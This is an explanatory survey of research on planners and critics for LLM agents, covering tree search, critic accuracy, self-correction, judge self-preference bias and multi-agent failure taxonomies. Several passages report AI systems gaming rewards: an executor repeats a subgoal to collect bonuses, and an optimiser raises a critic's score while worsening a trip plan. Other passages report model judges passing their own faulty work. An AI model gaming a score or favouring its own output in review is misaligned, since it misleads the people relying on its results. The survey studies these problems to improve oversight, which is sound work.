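*v* is the sum of the branch's earlier estimates, *c* is the number of times the search has tried the branch, *P* is the number of times it has reached the fork, and *C* sets how strongly it favours branches it has tried less often. Suppose a search has tried ten plans for a trip. Eight began with a train and got an average estimate of 0.7, while two began with a coach and averaged 0.5. With *C* at 1.5, the train scores 1.50 and the coach 2.11, so the search tries the coach next. The coach's second term shrinks as the search tries more coach plans, so if their estimates stay low, the search goes back to trains.

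Random steps are a poor test of a plan for using software tools, because nearly all random sequences fail. *SPIRAL*, by Zhang, Ganapavarapu and colleagues, replaces them with a language model's predictions and judgements. The same model acts as a planner that proposes the next tool call, a simulator that predicts what the tool would return without calling it, and a critic that scores how well the step serves the goal. The search gives equal weight to the critic's score and a basic validity check, and runs for 50 rounds.

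On DailyLifeAPIs, a benchmark of plans for everyday tools, SPIRAL reached 83.6% with the open model Llama 4 Maverick, while LATS, an earlier tree search for language models, reached 67.4%. Each method tried only the tasks that a single pass of step-by-step reasoning had failed, but its total also included the tasks that pass had solved. With the stronger planner Qwen 2.5 72B, SPIRAL's lead shrank to about three points (99.7% compared with 96.5%).

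Zhang and colleagues also ran SPIRAL with parts removed on all tasks. In each cell below, the first number is for DailyLifeAPIs and the second is for HuggingFace, a benchmark of plans that chain AI models together.

| Version | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| One pass, no search | 94.9%, 92.5% | 58.0%, 76.4% |
| Plain tree search | 86.3%, 89.4% | 80.2%, 73.4% |
| SPIRAL, same score for every step | 88.3%, 89.1% | 79.0%, 74.4% |
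| SPIRAL without the simulator | 92.9%, 69.5% | 81.0%, 55.3% |
| SPIRAL | 98.4%, 97.4% | 83.3%, 93.0% |

In three of the four comparisons, plain tree search did worse than no search at all. Giving it 50 rounds instead of 15 made almost no difference. SPIRAL did about as badly as plain search when every step received the same score, so most of its advantage comes from the critic's scores. On HuggingFace, SPIRAL without the simulator fell well below plain search, apparently because the critic's scores made the search worse when the critic had no predicted outcome to judge. With Llama 4 Maverick on DailyLifeAPIs, the differences between the search versions are too small to distinguish from chance.

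### How good the scores have to be

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, measured how accurate a critic must be for tree search to be useful. They tested it on two kinds of task, turning English questions into database queries and solving school mathematics problems with short programs. Their artificial critic compared each program with the right answer but reversed its score at a chosen rate. Tree search did worse than picking the best of several finished programs when the critic was accurate 80% of the time or less, and began to do better at 90%. It was also at least 10–20 times slower.

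Tree search is more sensitive to the critic's errors because it relies on the critic at every fork, while best-of-N uses each score once. If a search had to get five forks right and could never go back, a critic with 80% accuracy at each fork would keep it on the right path 33% of the time, and one with 90% accuracy would do so 59% of the time. A real tree search can go back, but only if later scores reveal the mistake.

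Real critics in 2024 often fell short of this standard. When GPT-4 Turbo was shown a right and a wrong program, it scored the right one higher about 76% of the time on database queries and 94% on mathematics. Today's models are probably better judges, and even in 2024 running the programs gave critics more evidence, but tree search still can't make up for a poor critic.

If the critic is weak, considering more plans can also make results worse. *OptimAI* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns written optimisation problems, such as finding the cheapest delivery schedule, into working code. A planner writes several strategies and a decider scores each from 1 to 10. If the code for one strategy keeps failing, the system can use a formula like the one above to switch to another. On a set of difficult problems, accuracy rose from 46% with one plan to 77% with four, then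 fell to 54% with eight. The researchers attribute the fall to the decider, which had more bad plans to choose from. All their percentages match fractions of 13, so the test probably contained only 13 problems, in which case the fall was three problems.

Removing only the planner raised the average number of code revisions from 1.7 to 7.8, and removing only the code critic raised it to 6.2. Removing the switching formula left accuracy at 69% but multiplied token use by 3.6.

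### Plans written as programs

Replanning whenever the situation changes takes many calls to the language model. *Code Driven Planning with Domain-Adaptive Critic* (Tian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reduces these calls with CoPiC, in which the language model writes programs that produce plans. For the task of putting a vase in a safe, a program might check whether the agent is holding the vase, then plan a route to the safe if it is or look for a vase if it isn't. The same program works in a different room without another call to the language model.

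CoPiC runs three such programs side by side, and each proposes a plan for the current situation. A small language model, TinyLlama, acts as the critic. It calculates how probable each plan's text is given a description of the situation, and corrects for length because longer texts tend to be less probable. It then picks a plan at random, favouring the more probable ones. Reinforcement learning trains the critic to assign higher probability to plans that lead to more reward over the whole task. After a batch of attempts, the large model reads a summary of the successes and failures and rewrites the programs.

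Tian and colleagues tested CoPiC on the household tasks of ALFWorld and the games NetHack and StarCraft II. On average, its success rate was 20 percentage points higher than that of four other planning methods, and it used 79% fewer tokens. The average includes some weak methods, but CoPiC also beat the best other method on each benchmark, by about 10 points on ALFWorld, 11 on NetHack and 29 on the hard StarCraft tasks. The large models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so a current model might write good programs with fewer corrections.

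Two experiments separate the optimiser's effect from the critic's, although both cover only a few kinds of ALFWorld task. In the first, Tian and colleagues replaced the critic with a random choice among the three plans, and success was 20–60% higher with the critic. In the second, they kept the trained critic fixed, discarded the programs and had the large model write new ones. The new programs completed 75.6% of tasks at first and 100% after four rounds of rewriting. Rewriting therefore added 24 points, but the critic had already learned from real rewards which plans work.

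### Learning to plan from past runs

An optimiser can also improve the planner itself, so that later plans start out better. Meta Plan Optimization, introduced in *MPO* (Xiong, Song and colleagues, 2025), trains a small planner to write general outlines for other agents to follow. For example, the outline for examining a CD under a desk lamp is to go where the CD might be, take it, go to the lamp and use the lamp. It doesn't mention particular shelves or drawers, which differ from one room to the next.

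GPT-4o first summarises successful runs as outlines, and the researchers correct them by hand. The planner, based on Llama 3.1 8B, learns to imitate these. It then writes five outlines for each training task, and an agent attempts the task five times with each one. The score of an outline *p* is the average completion rate over its *N* attempts:

*Q*(*p*) = (1/*N*) Σ *r*ᵢ

where *r*ᵢ is the share of the task completed in attempt *i*. For every task where the scores differ, the best and worst outlines form a pair. A method called direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the planner to make the better outline of each pair more likely and the worse one less likely.

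The table shows average completion on unseen tasks from ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. The first number in each cell is for ALFWorld.

| Agent | No outline | Planner trained by imitation | Planner also trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.6%, 56.0% | 91.0%, 59.5% | 93.3%, 67.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.4%, 42.2% | 43.3%, 45.6% | 52.2%, 55.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4%, 38.8% | 73.9%, 37.4% | 82.8%, 43.7% |

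For GPT-4o on ALFWorld, most of the gain came from having any outline. Training on pairs added only 2.3 points (about three of the 134 tasks), but it helped much more on ScienceWorld. Qwen2.5 7B did slightly worse with outlines from the imitation-trained planner. One such outline for finding a pillow included going to a side table, and the agent kept trying to go there. After training on pairs, the planner wrote "go to where the first pillow may be located" instead. A 3B model did worse even with the improved outlines, probably because it followed instructions poorly.

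Xiong and colleagues' method has no critic, so their results don't measure a critic's effect. The method scores each outline by how well an agent does when using it. This is better evidence than a language model's opinion, but it takes 25 runs per training task and works only where failed attempts do little harm. Five attempts per outline also give only a rough estimate of its success rate. If five outlines all had a true success rate of 50%, the best would on average appear to succeed 75% of the time and the worst 25%. Some training pairs therefore reflect luck, although its effect should largely cancel out over many tasks.

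### Plans that score well and work badly

A score that consistently omits something is more dangerous than a noisy one, because the optimiser can learn to exploit the omission. Suppose a critic scores a seaside trip only on its total price and on whether it includes a boat tour and a museum. The current plan costs €590. The optimiser replaces the €190 guesthouse with one an hour inland for €120, then swaps the €140 train for a €90 one that arrives after the boat has left. The total falls to €470 and the score rises with each change, but the traveller misses the tour. The critic's emphasis on price was useful while the plan was over budget, but after that, further optimisation raised the score while making the trip worse. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it.

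Fan and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained their Crafter executor. They gave it a small bonus the first time it achieved each subgoal in a plan. When they gave the bonus every time instead, the executor could get more reward by repeating one subgoal than by moving on to harder ones. Its score fell from 17.6% to 15.5%, slightly below the 16.1% it reached with no bonus.

A critic's scores can also be accurate on average but wrong about the highest-scoring plan. Parmar and colleagues found that plans their critic scored higher were more likely to lead to correct answers, yet choosing the highest-scoring plan made GPT-4o do worse on GPQA. One possible reason is that the highest score often goes to a plan the critic has overrated, which becomes more likely with each additional candidate. The risk is greater when the critic has only the plan's text to judge, since Oota and colleagues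 found that a language model's grades for plans were almost unrelated to whether the plans worked.

The safest remedy is to test the chosen plan against something that was not used to choose it. For the seaside trip, checking the timetable would reveal the missed boat.

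## What a critic can and cannot catch

A critic can accept faulty work (a false acceptance) or reject sound work (a false rejection). If it makes either mistake too often, the loop can do worse than a planner working alone.

### How the two errors change the result

Suppose a planner writes 100 plans, of which 60 are sound. The critic accepts 20% of the faulty plans and rejects 10% of the sound ones. It therefore accepts 8 faulty plans and 54 sound ones, so 87% of the accepted plans are sound. In general, if a share *b* of the plans is sound, and the critic accepts a share *a* of the faulty ones and rejects a share *r* of the sound ones, then

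sound share of accepted plans = *b*(1 − *r*) / (*b*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *b*)*a*)

The table starts from this example and changes one number at a time.

| Sound plans out of 100 | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Accepted plans | Sound share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | 10% | 54 sound, 8 faulty | 87% |
| 60 | 40% | 10% | 54 sound, 16 faulty | 77% |
| 60 | 20% | 40% | 36 sound, 8 faulty | 82% |
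| 20 | 20% | 10% | 18 sound, 16 faulty | 53% |

Doubling the false acceptance rate does more harm here than quadrupling the false rejection rate. False rejections mainly add extra rounds. If every new plan had the same chance of being sound, the loop would review 1.6 plans on average with a false rejection rate of 10%, and 2.3 with a rate of 40%. But a revision can be worse than the plan it replaces, so a false rejection can also leave the loop with a worse plan. The last row shows that, with the same critic, an accepted plan is much less likely to be sound when the planner is weak.

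A critic's overall accuracy can hide how poorly it identifies correct solutions. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 judge 500 solutions to graph colouring problems, in which no two connected points may share a colour. It was right 72% of the time, mostly because it rejected nearly everything and most of the solutions were wrong. It accepted only 5 of the 118 correct solutions, along with 25 of the 382 wrong ones, so only 17% of the solutions it accepted were correct, compared with 24% of all 500. On Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about restacking blocks, GPT-4 was also right 72% of the time, but its verdicts raised the share of sound plans from 31% to 67%.

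### What each kind of critic knows

A critic can correct a planner that has used its information poorly, but it needs new information to settle what the planner could not have known. Critics differ in how much new information they add.

A model that rereads its own work has no new information to check it against. It may notice an arithmetic error, but the reasoning that led to the error is still in its context and may mislead it again.

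A second model, or the same model with a fresh context window, can review the agent's work without the reasoning that produced it. A different model may also miss different errors. But neither has any new facts about the world. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) describes one such reviewer for a customer-service agent, which gets only the conversation, the company's policy and the tool descriptions, the same information the agent had.

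A critic that only rereads the record of a run could catch many failures, because agents often overlook evidence already in it. Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and found that 72% contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on the evidence. These percentages are approximate because a language model did the annotation.

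A critic with tools can check an agent's claims against the environment. In *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026), the critic works in a copy of the agent's environment and must check the live state of the app before judging. It may read anything but may not make changes. If an agent reports that it has booked a guesthouse, this critic can open the list of bookings, while a critic without tools can only judge whether the report is plausible. A critic with tools can still misread what it finds.

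An external check such as a plan validator goes through a plan in order, checking whether each action is possible and whether the plan reaches the goal. Its result is reliable, but only for the rules and goal it was given. If a traveller wants a quiet guesthouse and the goal doesn't include that, the validator can accept a plan that books a noisy one. Similarly, a test suite misses any bug that none of its tests covers.

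### The dispute over self-criticism

Researchers have disputed since 2023 whether a model can improve its work by criticising it without outside help. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which models answered a question, reviewed their answer and answered again. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review. The wrong options in that test often look relevant, and the request for criticism seems to have pushed the model towards them.

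Huang and colleagues found two reasons to doubt the gains that earlier studies had reported from self-correction. First, some studies, including the Reflexion study, used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. This rules out false rejections, because the model never revises a right answer. With the same help, GPT-4 rose to 97.5% on GSM8K. Second, the feedback prompt in the Self-Refine study included instructions missing from the original prompt. When Huang and colleagues put those instructions into the first prompt of a writing task, the model scored 81.8% on its first attempt and only 75.1% after correcting itself.

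Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4 on problems with exact rules. These were graph colouring, Blocksworld, Mystery Blocksworld (Blocksworld with misleading names for the actions) and the Game of 24 (combining four numbers to make 24). GPT-4 wrote solutions and criticised them for up to 15 rounds. In other runs, an external check acted as the critic instead. The table shows the percentage solved out of 100 problems of each kind. In the last column, GPT-4 made up to 15 separate attempts without feedback, and an external check picked out a correct one if there was one.

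| Problem | One attempt | GPT-4 as critic | External check that reports only "wrong" | External check that names the first error | Separate attempts with an external check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% |

Self-criticism made the results worse on three of the four problems. In graph colouring, GPT-4 kept rejecting correct solutions and then ran out of rounds on worse ones. The external check helped on all four, and separate attempts did about as well as attempts with feedback. Stechly and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit comes from having many guesses and a reliable way to recognise a right one. Blocksworld is a partial exception, because naming the first error there raised success from 60% to 87%,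 well above what separate attempts achieved.

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati and colleagues, 2024) draws a general design, called LLM-Modulo, from this line of work. The language model only suggests plans, and external checkers determine whether they are valid. Where no single checker covers everything, several each check part of the plan, and the plan must pass all of them. For a seaside trip, one checker might add up the prices while another compares the train times with the time of the boat tour.

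*The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, by Daneshi, Patra and colleagues, describes a more recent system that also keeps the language model out of top-level planning. A conventional planning program writes the travel plan, and language agents make the bookings. A monitor checks the state of the trip after each booking. If the booking failed, the agent tries again, but if it succeeded and conflicts with the plan or the schedule, the program writes a new plan.

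The strongest reply in favour of self-criticism came from Google DeepMind in December 2025. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, used one model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, as both planner and critic:

1. The planner receives the rules of the puzzle, some solved examples and the problem, and writes a plan.
2. The critic receives the rules, the problem and the plan. For each action, it looks up the conditions, checks whether they hold, and writes down the state that results. It then declares the plan correct, wrong or short of the goal.
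3. If the critic rejects the plan, the plan and the criticism go into the prompt for the next attempt. The loop allows ten such revisions.

An external validator graded the final plans but was not part of the loop. For comparison, the researchers also ran the loop with the validator as a perfect critic. Logistics problems involve delivering packages, and in Mini-Grid a robot must navigate rooms with locked doors.

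| Problem | No criticism | Self-criticism | Perfect critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 91.5% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 35.2% | 37.3% |
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Logistics, harder version | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% |
| Mini-Grid | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% |
| Mini-Grid, harder version | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% |

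When the critic judged each plan five times and the majority decided, success on the smaller Blocksworld problems rose further, to 89.3%. On the same problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%, but the smaller open model Gemma 2 27B didn't improve.

These results differ from the earlier ones mostly because the critic worked differently. Bohnet and colleagues removed parts of the critic's instructions one after another and ran the loop on 1,000 Blocksworld problems. About 56% of the planner's first plans were correct.

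| Critic's instructions | Success after ten revisions |
|---|---|
| Full instructions | 79.5% |
| Without the rules of the puzzle | 74.4% |
| Also without the three-part procedure for each action | 64.0% |
| Also without the instruction to check each action | 57.5% |

Almost all of the gain disappeared with the shortest instructions, which only asked the model to evaluate the plan and reason step by step. With the full instructions, the model was in effect carrying out a plan validator's procedure in writing. That procedure exists because a planning puzzle states the conditions for every action, whereas a school mathematics problem has no similar list to check an answer against.

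A better model explains less of the difference. When Bohnet and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the prompts from Stechly and colleagues' study, self-criticism raised its success on Blocksworld only from 40.3% to 47.3%. Adding step-by-step reasoning increased the gain to about 26 percentage points, but the gain was only nine points when the problems were in ordinary English instead of a formal planning language. Extra attempts probably explain little too, although the loop made about six model calls per problem and the baseline made one. In Stechly and colleagues' experiments, taking the most common of 15 answers raised success on Blocksworld by two points.

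The new critic also made different mistakes. It rarely rejected a sound plan, so it avoided the damage seen in graph colouring. Most of its errors were false acceptances, which lowered the score on the larger Blocksworld problems by about 13 points compared with a perfect critic. An external check is therefore still better where one exists, as LLM-Modulo's proponents argue, but self-criticism can be worthwhile when the rules are written down and there is no program to check them. All these models are at least two years old, and a current one might check each action without being told to.

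### Giving the critic a list of errors

Most tasks have no complete set of rules, but a critic can still work from a list of common faults. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, sort planning errors into six classes:

- misunderstanding the goal
- stopping early or leaving out part of the task
- breaking a constraint
- faulty logic, such as a missing prerequisite
- misusing a tool
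- inventing facts or results

They had six open models revise their plans with and without this list. In some runs each model criticised its own plan, and in others a separate critic did. The models either wrote a whole plan in advance or chose the next step in a task already under way. These are the average percentages of correct plans across the six models.

| Source of criticism | Whole plan | Next steps |
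|---|---|---|
| None | 22.9% | 71.2% |
| The planner, without the list | 26.3% | 63.3% |
| The planner, with the list | 44.6% | 66.2% |
| Separate critic, without the list | 37.7% | 74.9% |
| Separate critic, with the list | 53.7% | 75.9% |

The list improved whole plans more than the separate critic did, and using both worked best. Self-criticism made next-step choices worse because the models tended to change correct decisions. Even a separate critic improved those choices by only a few points, probably because the planner had already received much of the feedback it needed from the results of earlier steps.

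A language model graded these plans using the same six classes, so some of the improvement may come from plans that suit the grader better without working better. A second experiment tested this by carrying out the plans on ToolSandbox and τ²-bench, two benchmarks for agents that use tools. Gemini 3 Pro criticised each plan once using the list, and the model that wrote the plan then revised it. On τ²-bench, the share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's plans graded correct rose from 43.0% to 83.5%, but the average reward from carrying them out rose only from 0.62 to 0.69. Across the three models tested, carrying out the revised plans instead of the originals raised results by 0.03 to 0.07 on τ²-bench and by 3.4 to 5.5 points out of 100 on ToolSandbox.

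The improvement is therefore real but much smaller than the grades suggest. An ordinary loop might gain even less, because Gemini 3 Pro was a stronger model than those it advised. It also apparently knew more than a normal critic would, since the researchers had to instruct it not to leak hidden information about the tasks.

### Critics that judge their own model's work

When one model fills both roles, the critic may go easy on work that resembles its own. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, looked for this bias on tasks where a program could establish the right verdict. Twelve models produced answers and then judged them one criterion at a time. For each judge, the researchers calculated

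ratio = (share of its own failures that it passes) / (share of unrelated models' failures that it passes)

A ratio of 1 means no bias. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark where each criterion was a test the program had to pass, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 6 for the open model GPT-oss-120B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for Qwen3-235B. 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were right, so its large ratio reflects how rarely it passed other models' failures as well as how often it passed its own. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow simple instructions such as "no commas", the bias was statistically clear for only two of the twelve judges.

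A high ratio doesn't necessarily mean favouritism, since a model that misreads a problem will write the wrong program and may then approve it because of the same misreading. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter comparison, in which a judge that had answered a question wrongly was also shown another model's wrong answer to the same question. Llama 4 Scout, for example, chose its own wrong answer over a better one 35.3% of the time, only 6.5 percentage points more often than it chose the other model's wrong answer.

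About half of the earlier findings rechecked in the paper were no longer statistically significant after this correction. The paper's introduction attributes 89.6% of the measured bias to judges' uncertainty on hard questions, but its abstract uses the same figure for something else. Most of the models tested were much older than GPT-5, so GPT-5's result could still include some real favouritism.

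*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) also found harmful self-preference mainly where the judge was bad at the task itself, which is where a planner most needs a critic. In that study, longer reasoning before the verdict reduced the bias, but Roytburg and colleagues found little sign of this, and Pombal and colleagues found none on IFEval. Using judges from different model families is more dependable. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, a majority vote among five such judges reduced the bias but did not remove it. The judges should vote separately, since agents that see one another's answers tend to yield to the majority.

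Telling a critic who wrote the work biases its scores. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 and rate one another's choices. The elements were ready-made sentences, so no judge could recognise its own writing style. Without labels, self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the choices and excluded two judges whose scores varied too little to be informative. With labels, judges gave selections described as their own an average of about 4.9 out of 7, compared with 4.5 for those described as another model's. The effect was the same whether or not the label was true.

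Findings about how models rate story ideas may not apply to plans, but *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models also rate their own code changes as more correct than identical ones attributed to other models. Leaving the author's name out of the handoff takes no extra work, but it can't hide authorship from a model that rereads its own conversation.

### Comments that lead to a repair

Correctly rejecting a plan is of little use if the critic's comments mislead the planner. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (2026) examined comments on code that produces drawings. Some comments led to errors because the critic had invented a fault or misunderstood the drawing. Others were correct but too vague to act on, or did not say how to fix the fault. Even good comments sometimes failed because the model revising the code ignored them or applied only part of them.

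Revision can make many answers worse. *CriticGen* (2026) compared answers before and after revision. Mistral 7B, the weakest model tested, improved 57% of them and made 27% worse. CriticGen, a small model trained to turn its judgements into specific suggestions, improved 73% and made 7% worse. An orchestrator should therefore keep the earlier version and compare it with the new one before replacing it.

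Written criticism can still justify the extra tokens it uses. In *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), adding a separate criticism before each revision helped modestly in most settings. For example, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B improved from 55.6% to 58.0% on the mathematics benchmark MATH500.

A critic's comments are more useful when it has explicit criteria to check against. The list of six error classes provided these for whole plans, and the conditions for each action provided them in Blocksworld. People often need to adjust the criteria after reading the critic's verdicts, as Anthropic found with an evaluator that was too lenient.

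The critic should also support its verdict with evidence from running the work wherever possible. The brief in *From Uncertainty to Action* requires the critic to check the app first, then report on the requirements, whether the agent's claims are true, anything blocking progress and the main problem. The report ends with a one-line verdict and, if the work is wrong, a corrected next step that the agent can run.

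A critic's comment should name the fault and its location. In one of Bohnet and colleagues' examples, the critic reported that a plan failed at step 7 because it picked up block b1 from the table, when b1 was on another block. The next plan lifted b1 off that block instead. *Beyond Corrected Actions* uses a similarly short format, with one sentence on what was wrong followed by the action the agent should have taken. For the seaside trip, the comment might be "the boat leaves at 10:00 and the train in step 2 arrives at 10:40, so take an earlier train". This identifies the step to change, and anyone with a timetable can check it.

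## How often these systems fail, and at which step

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured failure rates between 41% and 86.7% for popular open-source multi-agent frameworks, mostly running on GPT-4o. The frameworks were not all tested on the same benchmark, so their rates aren't directly comparable. Some of the tasks were fairly easy, such as writing a Tic-Tac-Toe or Sudoku program.

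Failure rates are also high for some newer models. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, ran teams on GPT-5.4-mini and three small open models. The tasks came from GAIA, whose questions require searching the web and reading files, and AssistantBench, a set of time-consuming web tasks. Of 1,584 runs, 1,310 failed (83%). With GPT-5.4-mini and a central orchestrator, teams failed 64% of GAIA tasks and 79% of AssistantBench tasks. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably fail less often.

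### Fourteen kinds of failure

Cemri and colleagues also built a catalogue of failures, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Six experts read the records of 150 runs from five frameworks, averaging over 15,000 lines per run. They started without categories, noted what went wrong, and stopped when further records showed no new kinds of failure.

Three annotators then labelled five records independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. After three rounds of this, their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88, close to the maximum of 1. People who had not taken part in the discussions might agree less. On two frameworks outside the original five, human annotators reached a kappa of 0.79.

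OpenAI's model o1 labelled all 1,642 runs from seven frameworks. In a test against human labels, its kappa was 0.77. It found 77% of the failures that people had marked, and people had marked 83% of the failures it reported.

The table shows each kind of failure as a share of all the failures found. The figures come from the October 2025 version of the paper and differ from those in earlier versions. One run can contain several failures.

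| Category | Failure | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Disobeying the task specification | The result breaks a stated requirement | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | An agent acts outside its role | 1.5% |
| | Step repetition | An agent redoes finished work | 15.7% |
| | Loss of conversation history | Recent messages drop out of view | 2.8% |
| | Unaware of termination conditions | Agents don't recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
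| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Conversation reset | A dialogue starts again for no reason | 2.2% |
| | Failure to ask for clarification | An agent guesses when information is unclear | 6.8% |
| | Task derailment | The work drifts away from the goal | 7.4% |
| | Information withholding | An agent doesn't pass on something important | 0.85% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | An agent disregards a colleague's advice | 1.9% |
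| | Mismatch between reasoning and action | An agent does something other than what it reasoned it should do | 13.2% |
| Verification (23.5%) | Premature termination | The run ends before the work is done | 6.2% |
| | No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result properly | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect verification | A check passes faulty work | 9.1% |

The category names overstate the problem of coordination. The most common failure under "misalignment between agents" is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its own action, which can happen to an agent working alone. Withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, which require more than one agent, account for under 3% of failures.

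Many critics in these systems made only superficial checks, even when their prompts asked for thorough ones. In one case, reviewers in the ChatDev framework passed a chess program because it compiled, without checking it against the rules of chess.

Both the framework and the model affect the number of failures. ChatDev and MetaGPT each attempted 100 programming tasks with GPT-4o. ChatDev had more labelled failures than MetaGPT (264 compared with 162) but fewer verification failures (30 compared with 77). Cemri and colleagues attribute the lower number of verification failures to ChatDev's separate review and testing phases. Changing the model made a larger difference. MetaGPT had 213 failures with the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 580 with the much smaller CodeLlama-7B.

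### What the repairs achieved

Cemri and colleagues tested two repairs to ChatDev on 32 programming tasks. In some runs, the chief product officer agent had ended discussions without the chief executive agent's agreement, so the first repair clarified the roles and gave the chief executive the final say. The second repair checked the program against the overall goal and sent it back for revision, up to a maximum number of rounds. Success rose from 25.0% to 34.4% with the first repair and to 40.6% with the second. These gains are three and five more tasks, so they could be due to chance. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, neither repair added more than two percentage points.

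With GPT-4, a better prompt that included a verification section raised the accuracy of AG2, another framework, on school mathematics from 84.75% to 89.75%. A new arrangement of specialised agents raised it to only 85.5%. With GPT-4o, each change brought accuracy to about 89%.

Cemri and colleagues argue that better models alone won't remove these failures and that teams need better organisation. The ChatDev results suggest that better organisation can help even with the same model, but they don't show how many of the failures would remain with a stronger one. The difference between Qwen and CodeLlama suggests that the model matters a great deal.

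### Symptoms and causes

Common failures aren't necessarily harmful. In the ChatDev and MetaGPT runs that o1 labelled, incorrect verification appeared in 17–20% of successful runs and 25–28% of failed ones. Failure to recognise when to stop appeared only in failed runs, but the percentages imply just two such runs per framework.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to newer models and found a much stronger link between verification and success. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. The gaps for the open models Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B were 40 and 44 percentage points. Part of this link may be circular, because a wrong final answer is a sign that a check failed. Step repetition was common in both failed and successful runs with Gemini (71% and 59%), so some repetition may be part of exploring.

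Agents running on still newer models also fail to check one another's claims. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied over 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or companies, using models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol. They found no case of an agent going back to a source to check another agent's factual claim.

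MAST's labels mostly describe visible failures rather than their causes. Wang, Wen and colleagues traced 44 cases of incorrect verification to their origins. Sixteen began with a wrong decision, 16 with an invented fact, six with a garbled handoff, four with a misread observation and two with a defective brief. A developer would need a different check for each cause. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that developers also can't use MAST to predict which failures a planned design will have.

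### What changes in longer tasks

Wang, Bai and colleagues used the HORIZON benchmark to show that agents succeeded far less often as tasks grew longer. HORIZON mostly tests single agents, so it helps to separate the effects of a long task from those of a team. The researchers measured a task's length by the fewest actions a perfect agent would need, so a headphone purchase that needs eight actions is a short task even if an agent takes 50. They lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps, such as permission checks, or by joining several tasks together.

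Success rates fell most steeply for a simulated pair of robot arms. GPT-5-mini completed 93% of the shortest tasks, then 41%, 26% and 7% as the tasks grew longer. Claude 4 Sonnet's success rate fell from 96% to 4%. The middle figures varied widely between repeated runs, but the overall fall is much too large to be explained by a constant failure rate compounding over more subtasks. An agent with a 93% chance of completing each subtask would need more than 30 subtasks in a row before its success rate fell to 7%, and these tasks were much shorter.

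A model sorted the failures from more than 3,100 runs into seven categories. The runs covered websites, operating systems, databases and robots. Four categories accounted for 72.5% of failures: misreading the environment, misunderstanding the instructions, planning badly, and building on earlier mistakes. The rest came from running out of memory, forgetting a constraint that was still in the context window, and making false assumptions.

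Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures dominate long tasks. But the two memory categories and false assumptions together account for 27.5%, so memory cannot be the main problem overall. The labels are also uncertain because two experts who labelled the same 40 runs agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.61), although the model's agreement with one human annotator was higher, at 0.84.

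### When every step works and the plan fails

An agent can carry out every step correctly and still fail because the plan was wrong. In one of HORIZON's database examples, an agent moving data to a new system deletes the backup before the transfer has finished. The deletion is a valid command and works as intended, but when the transfer then fails, there is no backup to restore.

Such plans usually have a missing step, a bad order or the wrong goal. For example, one of HORIZON's robot plans stacks blocks before clearing the space they need. A critic that checks only whether each command succeeded will accept these plans. To catch the backup error, it has to work through the plan before it runs, record the state after each step, and check whether a later step might need something an earlier one removed.

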